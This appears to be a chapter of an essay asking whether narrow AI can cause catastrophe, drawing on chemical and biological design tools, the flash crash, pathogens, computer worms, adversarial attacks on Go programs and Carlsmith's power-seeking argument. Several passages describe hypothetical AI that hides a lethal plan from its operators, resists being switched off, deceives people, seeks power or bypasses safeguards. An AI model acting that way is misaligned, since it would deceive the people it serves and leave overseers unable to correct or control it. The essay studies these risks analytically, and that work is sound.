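The best-known test of misuse concerns chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software called MegaSyn that proposes molecules for new drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had it search instead for toxic molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. It proposed 40,000 in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The list included VX itself, other known chemical weapons and many new substances.

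That is almost two molecules per second from a program that is narrow by any definition. The researchers did everything else. They had the idea, knew which property to ask for, found the data and did the programming. They were also experts who had built such software for a living, so we can learn little from the test about what an amateur could have done.

The list was also a long way from a weapon. Urbina and colleagues described its contents as "virtual potential toxic molecules". The molecules existed only in a computer, and their toxicity was a prediction. An attacker would have had to choose among 40,000 candidates, make one, check that it worked and find a way to expose people to it. The list included VX, which suggests that some of the predictions were good, but an attacker would not need AI to think of VX. Von Csefalvay (2022) quotes Urbina and colleagues' description in a sceptical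 reply, *A different shade of grey*. He calls the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and says the world already has enough chemical weapons.

Chemical weapons also don't reproduce, so killing ten million people would take an enormous quantity. Diseases don't have that limit. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by a committee of American scientists, compared three ways to misuse specialized biological AI:

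- Tools could already design toxins, but the harm would probably be local.
- They might predict some features that make an existing germ more dangerous, but they had too little data to do so well.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so.

Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The designs were based on a small, well-known phage and were harmless to people. A later study found that Evo 2's working designs stay close to existing viruses. As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory.

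The phages are still a long way from a pandemic virus. Chan and colleagues describe a series of separate achievements, from predicting a protein's shape to designing a gene, a whole genome, a living organism and finally a dangerous organism. To cause a pandemic, a virus has to infect people, make them ill, spread between them and get past their immune systems, and a design that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others.

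Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 biological tools in 76 countries. Some are more worrying than others. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties, and examined 57 leading tools in detail (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). They rated each tool on how much its abilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was.

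RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools a red rating, for high concern, and another 15 an amber rating, which calls for a closer look at each case. Several of the red tools could do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic virus escape immunity. Of the tools that the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download copies that could not then be recalled. The analysts found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

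The ratings are useful for deciding which tools to test further. They don't show that anyone could build a weapon with a red tool. A tool that predicts dangerous mutations could also help scientists prepare a vaccine against them.

Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. That makes the tools a good test of the claim that narrow AI can be dangerous. They also take skill to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a user often has to understand the biology, choose a suitable tool, prepare its input, write scripts to run it, interpret its technical output and combine several tools into one process. Then somebody has to make the design in a laboratory. The tool has one very strong ability, but it depends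 on people's judgement to connect that ability to everything else.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the person matters so much. Suppose an attack takes five steps (design, materials, production, testing and release), and a novice has a 10% chance of managing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of managing all five is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. A perfect design tool makes the first step certain and raises the total to one in 10,000. Now suppose that a well-funded state laboratory also has a 10% chance of solving the design problem but a 90% chance at each of the other steps. Its total is $0.1 \times 0.9^4$, or about 7%. The same tool raises this to about 66%.

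These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A tool that solves one problem helps most when that problem is the only one left. Narrow tools are therefore most dangerous in the hands of experts and organisations that already have nearly everything else they need. There are fewer of these than of the amateurs who feature in many discussions of AI and terrorism. Chan and colleagues' biosecurity review makes the related point that states may gain less from AI relative to their existing abilities, but that a modest gain could matter more when they also have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

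Defences can target the same chain of steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and why. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that carry out these checks. As described there, the requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, who include some of the people it is most important to catch. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers who proposed nine countermeasures described AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable with the right safeguards. If they are right, the danger of a given tool could fall over the next few years even as such tools improve.

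### The tool fails in a critical system

A narrow system can also do harm when nobody wants it to. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their findings.

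Markets were already falling that day because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of share prices. The program targeted sales equal to 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

At that rate, the program would finish once the whole market had traded about 833,000 contracts ($75{,}000 / 0.09$), however quickly that happened. The rule made some sense on a normal day, when high volume usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May, high-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and began selling them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.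 Volume rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

The fall soon spread. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the disruption from one to another within minutes. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate committee that the Dow Jones index, already down 3.9%, lost a further 573 points in five minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers began to return, and by 3 p.m. most shares were back at reasonable prices.

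None of these programs had general intelligence, and that was part of the problem. A person selling $4.1 billion of contracts would probably have noticed the price collapsing and stopped. The people who wrote the rules and connected the programs to the market had to use their judgement in advance, and they did not foresee a day when volume would be so misleading.

It is less clear how much the selling program contributed. Chilton found "no one culprit". Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that after five months the regulators had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market using software that placed and cancelled large orders, so deliberate misuse may also have played a part.

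The flash crash was also nowhere near a catastrophe in Sotala's sense. The losses were financial, and most of the fall reversed within half an hour. A five-second pause could help because a market can stop and restart without much damage. That is harder for a power grid or a hospital, and a nuclear strike on a city can't be undone. The crash is good evidence that simple programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, faster than people can react, but whether such a failure could kill millions depends on what the programs control.

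Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Turchin and Denkenberger call them among the most automated weapons, because an early warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide. Computer errors have been among the main causes of past false alarms, and people have prevented disaster by doubting the machines. The most famous of these people is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983. Replacing him with a program that treated sensor warnings as real would have made the system more dangerous without making any part of it more intelligent.

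A narrow system in a critical position can cause a catastrophe by making an error at a bad moment, when nobody can correct it in time. This requires less capability from the AI than misuse does, because the system doesn't have to invent anything or outwit anyone. Whether it can happen depends on which systems people choose to automate and how they connect them.

### The tool acts by itself

On the remaining route, an AI pursues a harmful plan that no person chose. In a thought experiment from an online discussion, partly due to Toby Ord, a narrow AI designs medicines. It knows a great deal about biology and epidemiology but nothing else. Its developers give it the goal of minimising the number of human deaths fifty years from now. The surest way to achieve this is to have far fewer people alive by then, so the AI designs a drug that improves people's health during the years of safety testing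 and causes sterility or death later.

The AI in this story is extremely good at one thing and takes a badly worded goal literally. It doesn't hate anyone or want power. People would outmatch it in almost every other area, and it couldn't plan for their countermeasures. Even so, the inventor of the example thought it dangerous enough to show that general intelligence isn't the only threat.

One of several objections in the comments was that an AI with no understanding of human minds would have no reason to hide its plan. Its operators could ask for a full explanation, see that the drug kills people and correct the goal. Others replied that the AI might produce only a chemical structure and a list of expected benefits, including "reduced mortality", and nobody would realise what the phrase meant. Operators who kept rejecting designs with alarming explanations might also end up selecting one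 whose explanation only sounded harmless.

Another objection was that the example gives the AI knowledge from outside its field. To reduce deaths by reducing the population, it has to model the whole population over decades, which a drug-design program has no need to do. Its developers also have to choose a strange goal. A sensible goal would be to reduce the risk of death for existing patients, and medical statisticians normally measure deaths as a share of the population. One reader doubted that a narrow system could have a concept of death. The reply was that for drug design, whether the heart has stopped is probably a good enough definition.

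The objections about scope are the strongest. The AI needs some knowledge about people to be deadly, though only a little, and a real drug-design program works with much shorter-term measures, such as how well a molecule binds to a protein. The example also depends heavily on people, who choose the goal, fail to understand the design, approve the drug, manufacture it and persuade millions of patients to take it. If any of these is missing, the plan fails, because the AI can't do any of them itself.

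People might willingly give an AI more independence. Sotala lists reasons they might, such as competition between companies, confidence that the AI is safe, or desperation. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a company. If its advice has never been wrong, managers may not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it, so the AI is in control in practice. This could happen with a fairly narrow adviser, such as one that sets prices or plans investments. But the adviser would control only the decisions it was competent to make, using the company's money and staff.

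Sotala also suggests that an AI might turn against people long before it was likely to win. An AI competing with others might expect a rival to overtake it and decide that a poor chance now was better than none later. Society could then face a series of failed takeovers, some of them catastrophic. Such an AI would not need to be superintelligent, but it would be less narrow, because it would have to understand its own situation, its rivals and the people who might stop it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues forcefully for taking narrow AI seriously, but concedes that loss of control depends on AGI.

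### Specialist skills in general models

The Transformer article predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". By late 2026 this looked only half right, because many of the most worrying abilities were in general-purpose models that were also very good at many other things.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case. The AI systems that found security holes in Linux were doing highly specialized work that an attacker also needs to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers cyber offence, along with weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, and that rules Anthropic proposed in June also cover offensive cyber operations. Both companies build general-purpose models. Their lists of risks show where they expect danger to come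 from, but don't measure how skilled those models are at attacking.

There is a similar trend in biology. Chan and colleagues' biosecurity review reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. In other tests, every general-purpose agent beat the median human expert at several computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

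This weakens the case that narrow systems in particular are the danger. A general-purpose model may find a security hole by drawing on everything it has learned about programming, language and how people make mistakes, so we can't conclude that a system without that background would be equally good at it. Showing that narrow AI is dangerous would require examples of narrow systems, such as the biological tools, and a design from one of those tools is still a long way from causing real harm.

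Sotala's own claim, that a system could be dangerous without being better than people at everything, has stronger support. The models of 2026 have superhuman skills in some dangerous areas, although Genewein and colleagues don't count them as AGI. So a crucial capability can arrive before human-level AI does, even if in a broad system with uneven abilities.

General-purpose models also make narrow tools more dangerous, because they can do part of what the expert used to do. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes agents that choose a biological tool, prepare its input, interpret the results and pass them on to the next tool. Early tests suggest that agents can already do some of this. Zakaria argues that the risk from biological tools "fundamentally changes" when people connect them to general-purpose AI. Safeguards inside a tool may not help much, since an agent might bypass or disable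 them.

So far AI has helped people much more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate at computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised study of physical laboratory work, 153 people attempted tasks like those needed to produce a virus. Access to the AI models of mid-2025 didn't make people significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though those with access made somewhat more progress. Other researchers think this result understates the risk, because hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than people assume and the models have improved since. Laboratory robots could also take over some of the physical work.

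In the earlier example, a perfect design tool left the novice with one chance in 10,000. If a general-purpose assistant raised the novice's chance at each of the five steps to 50%, the total would be about 3%, more than 300 times as high, even though the assistant was worse at design than the specialized tool. A ban on general-purpose AI would take away that assistant, but the state laboratory, which never needed it, would still have the specialized tool.

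## What do insects, microbes and computer worms show about danger without human-level minds?

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa, according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). The parasite that causes it is a single cell, and the mosquitoes that carry it between people have tiny brains. At the 2024 rate, malaria kills ten million people, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, about every 16 years. Other diseases have killed much faster. Grey and Segerie give the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as examples of catastrophes that humanity survived.

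Something with no mind can kill on the scale that people fear from AI. But we can learn little about AI from this unless programs and machines could do damage the way diseases and pests do.

### Numbers and new hosts

Chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, causes the disease that has done the most recorded damage to wildlife. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked the disease to the decline of at least 501 species over half a century, including 90 that are presumed extinct. Only 12% of the 501 showed signs of recovery, and 39% were still declining.

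Other biologists dispute these numbers. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020), in a *Comment* on the paper, called the data and methods behind the 501 "deficient" and said that nobody yet knows which species the disease affects, or how many. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in their *Response to Comment*, stood by the figure and called the criticism narrow. The true number could also be higher. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had tested only 2,525 of more than 8,400 known amphibian species for the fungus, and had found it in 55% of those tested. Even critics of the figure agree that amphibians are in serious trouble.

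*Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, a 2008 article, calls the fungus a weak organism that keepers can clear from captive frogs rather quickly. But late in the disease, the fungus on a single frog probably releases hundreds of millions of spores, and nobody can treat every frog in a rainforest. People therefore have no hope of eradicating the fungus, even though they can easily kill any one copy.

Diseases also benefit from reaching hosts that have never encountered them, even though they usually do better against hosts they have evolved alongside. *Are novel or locally adapted pathogens more devastating and why?* tests an explanation for this on chytrid fungus. The fungus did better on average against amphibians from its own area, but its effects on unfamiliar ones varied so much that some combinations were still deadly. If trade carries a fungus to enough new places, it will eventually reach a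 species that has no defence. Scheele and colleagues blame trade and development for breaking down the barriers that once contained such diseases.

Larger organisms cause similar harm. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2023 that invasive species, which people have carried to places where they do harm, cost the world more than $423 billion a year. They had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions due mainly to invasive species happened on islands. Chytrid fungus likewise did most harm to frogs with small ranges. Humans live on every continent and in almost every climate, so these extinctions are poor evidence that a disease or pest could drive humans extinct.

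### Adapting without a plan

Natural selection can make malaria parasites resistant to a drug even though they can't think, because the parasites that happen to survive the drug are the ones that reproduce. WHO reports confirmed or suspected resistance to malaria drugs in at least eight African countries. In 48 countries, mosquitoes have become resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides used on bed nets.

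Some malaria parasites have even evolved to escape detection, which looks like concealment although they aren't trying to hide. Many rapid malaria tests look for a protein that the parasite makes using a gene called *pfhrp2*, which some parasites have lost. A patient who carries these parasites can test negative and go untreated, so the parasites survive to infect someone else.

Natural selection can only favour variants that already exist, though, so it can't adapt parasites to a drug that nobody has used yet. People can plan ahead, and 24 countries have added malaria vaccines to their routine programmes since 2021. WHO estimates that newer tools, including vaccines and better nets, prevented a million deaths in 2024. But people haven't beaten malaria yet, and there were about nine million more cases in 2024 than the year before.

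### The screwworm's defeat and return

People have done much better against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other warm-blooded animals. A severe infestation can kill an animal within one to two weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) explains how the United States got rid of it. Female screwworms generally mate only once, so the government bred the flies in huge numbers, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A wild female that mated with a sterile male laid eggs that never hatched.

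A simple model shows why this works so well. Suppose there are $N$ wild males and people release $S$ sterile ones in each generation. If females mate with whichever male they meet, a share $N/(N+S)$ of them lay fertile eggs. If the population would otherwise multiply by $R$, the number of wild males in the next generation is

$$N' = R\,N\,\frac{N}{N+S}$$

Suppose a fly population has a million wild males and would normally grow fivefold each generation. If nine million sterile males are released every generation, the number of wild males falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and finally zero. This method becomes more effective as the flies get rarer, whereas with insecticide the last few insects are the hardest to reach.

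The United States declared itself free of screwworm in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién Gap in eastern Panama, where planes kept dropping sterile flies to maintain a permanent barrier. People had studied how the insect mates and used that against it. The flies could not learn why their eggs weren't hatching or exploit human behaviour in a comparable way.

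The barrier held for years, but screwworms spread beyond it in 2023, reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and turned up in a Texas calf in June 2026. By October, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). In November, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas* (Kite, 2026) put the number of confirmed U.S. cases at 128, up from 45 in August. No person had caught the parasite inside the United States, according to CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*.

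No government has officially explained the failure. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible causes:

- The number of cattle in the Darién region doubled between 2006 and 2022.
- Farmers there didn't know enough about treating wounds.
- The factory in Panama had trouble getting good supplies.
- After decades of breeding in captivity, the sterile males may have become worse at competing for mates.

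*Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US* (Saltman, 2026) attributes the comeback to organised crime. On any of these accounts, the fly came back because people let their defences get worse or made its spread easier. If the captive strain did deteriorate, evolution may have helped the screwworm by acting on the flies people were breeding to destroy it.

The model also shows why it is so hard to catch up. The wild population shrinks only if $S$ is greater than $(R-1)N$. With three million wild males at the start, the same nine million sterile flies would let the population grow to 3.75 million. Agri-Pulse reported in June 2026 that clearing past American outbreaks had taken about 500 million sterile flies a week, and that only 100 million were available. A new factory in Mexico should add 100 million by the end of the year and one in Texas another 300 million, but the Texas factory won't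 open until autumn 2027. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported that at the end of November the screwworm was still spreading and sterile flies were still in short supply.

### Programs that copy themselves

Software can copy itself far faster than any fly can breed. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The program got into each machine by guessing passwords or using known kinds of flaws in common software, then searched for more machines to infect. A program that spreads like this is called a worm. This one infected about 6,000 computers, according to a rough but often repeated estimate.

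The Morris worm made many computers too slow to use, without deleting anything, because too many copies ran at once. Morris had tried to prevent this by making each new copy check whether another was already on the machine. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by faking a positive answer, so Morris made about one copy in seven stay regardless. That proportion was too high, and a computer that received 70 copies would end up running about ten. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and sent out fixes within days.

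Later computer worms spread much faster. In 2003 a worm called Slammer doubled in number about every 8.5 seconds at first and infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000, within ten minutes. Screwworms, by comparison, took more than three years to get from Panama to Texas. Nobody can organise a defence in ten minutes, so only protection that people have already installed helps against a worm like Slammer.

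NotPetya, a worm that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to the White House. The hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread using a hacking tool stolen from the American government and passwords collected from the memory of infected computers, so a single out-of-date machine could expose a whole network of up-to-date ones. It then scrambled the data on infected computers beyond recovery. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk recovered a vital part of its network data only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the attack.

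Copying, numbers and speed can make software dangerous too, and software surpasses living things in all three. Software also depends on fit to a niche. A worm needs many computers with the same weakness, much as chytrid fungus needs frogs without a defence, and companies create that niche by all running the same few programs.

These worms lacked the ability to change. Malaria parasites mutate, so some eventually survive a new drug. Copies of a worm are identical, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. Once people had closed the security holes that NotPetya used, it couldn't find others. Worms also need computers that people power and repair, so a worm that destroyed every computer would destroy itself.

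AI could remove the first of these limits. A worm that included a good enough AI model could look for a new security hole whenever people fixed the old one. But that would take real skill at hacking, so the worm would no longer be an example of harm without intelligence.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems might also evolve without any single system planning it. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as things vary, later generations keep some traits of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI meets these conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI that gains influence and resists being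 switched off, and in some cases AI that deceives people, even if no developer wants those traits.

Even a small advantage can let one kind of AI system displace nearly all its rivals. Suppose it multiplies 10% more than they do each time developers replace their systems. The ratio of its numbers to theirs then grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, and its share rises from 1% to 99% in about 97 rounds. That takes almost a century if developers replace their systems yearly, which leaves plenty of time to notice, but less than two years if they replace them weekly.

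The weak point of the argument is that the arithmetic doesn't determine which traits have the advantage. People also do a lot of the selecting. They bred wolves into dogs, which are much safer to live with, and customers will stop paying for an AI that cheats them, but only if they catch it. If developers discard every system that fails a safety test, they keep the safe systems along with any dangerous ones that the test misses, just as malaria tests miss parasites without *pfhrp2*. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most convincing for traits that are advantageous and hard to detect. It is also mainly about AI that will eventually be more capable than people, so it gives less reason to worry about a population of systems that stay simple.

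### Drones

A drone can harm people directly, whereas a computer worm can harm them only through the computers they depend on. A drone also doesn't need much intelligence to fly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. It had learned by trial and error, mostly in simulation. One neural network spotted the gates, and another turned the drone's estimated position and speed into flight commands. The second network had just two layers of 128 units, which is tiny compared with a language model.

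Swift was also brittle. It hadn't learned to carry on after a crash, as human pilots often could if the drone still worked, and a change in the lighting could stop it from recognising the gates. These weaknesses may not last. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single camera, beat three former champions of a professional league in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

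To kill someone, an armed drone has to fly, recognise a target and set off its explosive at the right moment. Insects can do the first two, and the third takes only a simple mechanism. Unlike insects, however, drones can't reproduce, so although anyone can copy the software, each drone has to be manufactured. If each drone kills at most one person, killing ten million people requires at least ten million drones, and enough factories and batteries to produce them. Production on that scale is conceivable, since Ukraine said it had made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them for human pilots. But an attack that large would need a large industrial state behind it, and the people in that state would supply the intelligence the drones lack.

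### Extinction

People have wiped out many other species. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that could grow to eight metres or more, lasted 27 years after European explorers came across it in 1741. The passenger pigeon went from billions of birds in the nineteenth century to none in 1914. Hunters killed both for food or money, without setting out to destroy the species. When the animals became scarce, the hunters could travel further or live on something else, whereas most predators that depend on one kind of prey decline along with it.

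Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record our extinction. But if mindless things often came close to causing human extinction, we should expect some near misses in recorded history. Even the Black Death left about two-thirds of Europe alive. The record supports the claim that something without a mind can kill millions of people, but it gives very little support to the idea that such a thing could defeat all of humanity while people were trying to stop it.

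People can also learn from one disaster in time to limit the next. After chytrid fungus had devastated the world's frogs, a related fungus that kills salamanders appeared. The New York Times (2019) reported that researchers quickly identified it, tested how dangerous it was and, with the help of new trade barriers, had so far kept it from threatening any other species. This worked because the fungus couldn't respond to what the researchers were learning. We can't infer from the history of insects, fungi or computer worms how well people would do against an AI that could read their plans, understand what the trade barriers were for and find another route.

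## What does generality add to the danger, and must ability be superhuman too?

A narrow AI might be nearly as helpless as the salamander fungus once people changed their defences. Suppose a program is superb at breaking into computers but can do nothing else. If its victims unplug their machines and work on paper for a week, the program has no other way to attack them. A human criminal could still bribe an employee or break into the office, because criminals know about people and buildings as well as computers.

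The program can't adapt to a defence outside its own field or make a plan that combines several fields, such as stealing money to rent more computers. It also doesn't understand its own situation, so it can't foresee that people will try to switch it off. A more general system might have none of these weaknesses. This is the main reason to expect loss of control to depend on generality, even if one strong ability is enough for misuse.

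### Situations nobody foresaw

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that designing a system to act safely in thousands of contexts, including ones nobody foresaw, is a "qualitatively different problem" from making a narrow system safe. A toaster's designers make sure that bread and a heating element are safe together. Somebody may start a fire by putting a cloth in the toaster, but there is a limit to what can go wrong with it.

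Deep Blue's programmers couldn't choose its chess moves in advance, because then it would have played no better than they did. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. This unpredictability was harmless because Deep Blue could only move chess pieces.

A general system would also choose actions its designers couldn't predict, but in any area of life. The designers couldn't check each action in advance. They would have to define good behaviour by its results, such as not harming people, which works only if the system itself can foresee those results. They would therefore need to verify what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers to an engineer who has no idea how a new aeroplane will fly, perhaps by flapping its wings, but promises that it is very safe.

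The difference is real, but it depends partly on where people use a system. Even the simple share-selling program in the flash crash met a situation its programmers hadn't foreseen, and it kept following its rule. A general system might instead work out what had changed and keep pursuing its goal effectively, as astronauts did on the Moon although none of their ancestors had dealt with a vacuum. This ability is an advantage when the goal is good, but it makes a system with a bad goal seriously dangerous.

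### Beating a superhuman Go program

Experiments with the board game Go show that a superhuman program can play very badly in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and is far better than any person.

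The attacking program repeatedly played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could get KataGo's evaluation of any position but had no access to KataGo's internal workings. After using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Yet amateurs could beat the attacking program at ordinary Go.

The attacker's trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture it. Letting KataGo search longer didn't solve the problem, since the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the other programs with the same weakness.

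In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix this weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, which was to add examples of the ring trick to the program's training. The original attacker then stopped winning. But after further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defence had, the attacker won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the trick. Another attacker won 91% of its games with a completely new trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from capturing a stone in return.

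Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network to test whether the usual kind caused the weakness. It reached professional level but also lost to the ring trick.

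In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer offered one reason these repairs fail. The ring can vary in size and in many other ways, so the trick has an enormous number of versions. People can easily defend against all of them once somebody has explained the idea, but KataGo seems to learn particular versions without learning the idea.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to stop a narrow AI, because even a system unbeatable in normal conditions may have a simple weakness. But the experiments don't show that narrowness causes such weaknesses. KataGo was frozen during the attacks, so it couldn't have learned from its defeats however broad its knowledge was. Tseng and colleagues point out that language models, which are much more general, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

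The attackers also had a copy of KataGo to practise on. People facing a dangerous AI might not have a copy or a second chance. Weaknesses like this can also help criminals. If a company used AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a criminal who found the equivalent of the ring trick could get past it every time.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

KataGo never tried to stop anyone from finding its weakness. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) treats such resistance as the crucial difference between ordinary technology and the AI systems he worries about. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He accepts that germs and computer viruses are a closer comparison, because they are built to copy themselves, but they can't reason about how to defeat the people fighting them.

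Carlsmith thinks an AI system could become this kind of opponent if it met three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained or lost power over people and its surroundings.

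The last condition, strategic awareness, would make planning dangerous. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board. A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use the answers in its plans. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so a system could seek them even if its objective, such as proving a theorem, had nothing to do with power.

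All three conditions together don't make a catastrophe certain. Developers would also have to build and use such systems, fail to give them safe objectives, and then fail to contain them. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He called the original figure subjective and highly unstable.

Carlsmith doesn't think a system needs to be AGI or superintelligent to meet his conditions. But strategic awareness requires broad knowledge. To predict what would happen if it resisted being switched off, a system has to know something about computers, companies, laws and human behaviour. It could still be bad at most practical tasks. On this account, a system needs broad understanding but superhuman skill in only a few areas. Sotala's "dumb" AGI would fit this description.

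Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* similarly places the most acute risks in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It treats systems that lack any one of these properties as easier to manage, and systems that lack two as easier still. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be autonomous and general but not very capable. A system could also be capable and general but passive, acting only when asked.

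Aguirre sets the bar for intelligence higher than Carlsmith does. In the chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?" of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Carlsmith's system has to beat the best people at only some tasks, so it could arrive well before Aguirre's full AGI.

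Aguirre's account works better for loss of control than for misuse. A passive system won't take over the world on its own initiative, but it might still design a virus for anyone who asks, and the person who asked would provide the autonomy. Autonomy is also much easier to add to a system than breadth, so a capable, general system that is safe only because it is passive may not stay safe for long. Developers can turn a general model that answers questions into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it act and keeps it working towards a goal. Making a chess engine understand politics would require building a different system.

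### Would human level be enough?

Carlsmith's conditions require a system to be superhuman at something. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drops even that requirement. He argues that the number of AI systems is itself a reason to worry, and his calculation starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it.

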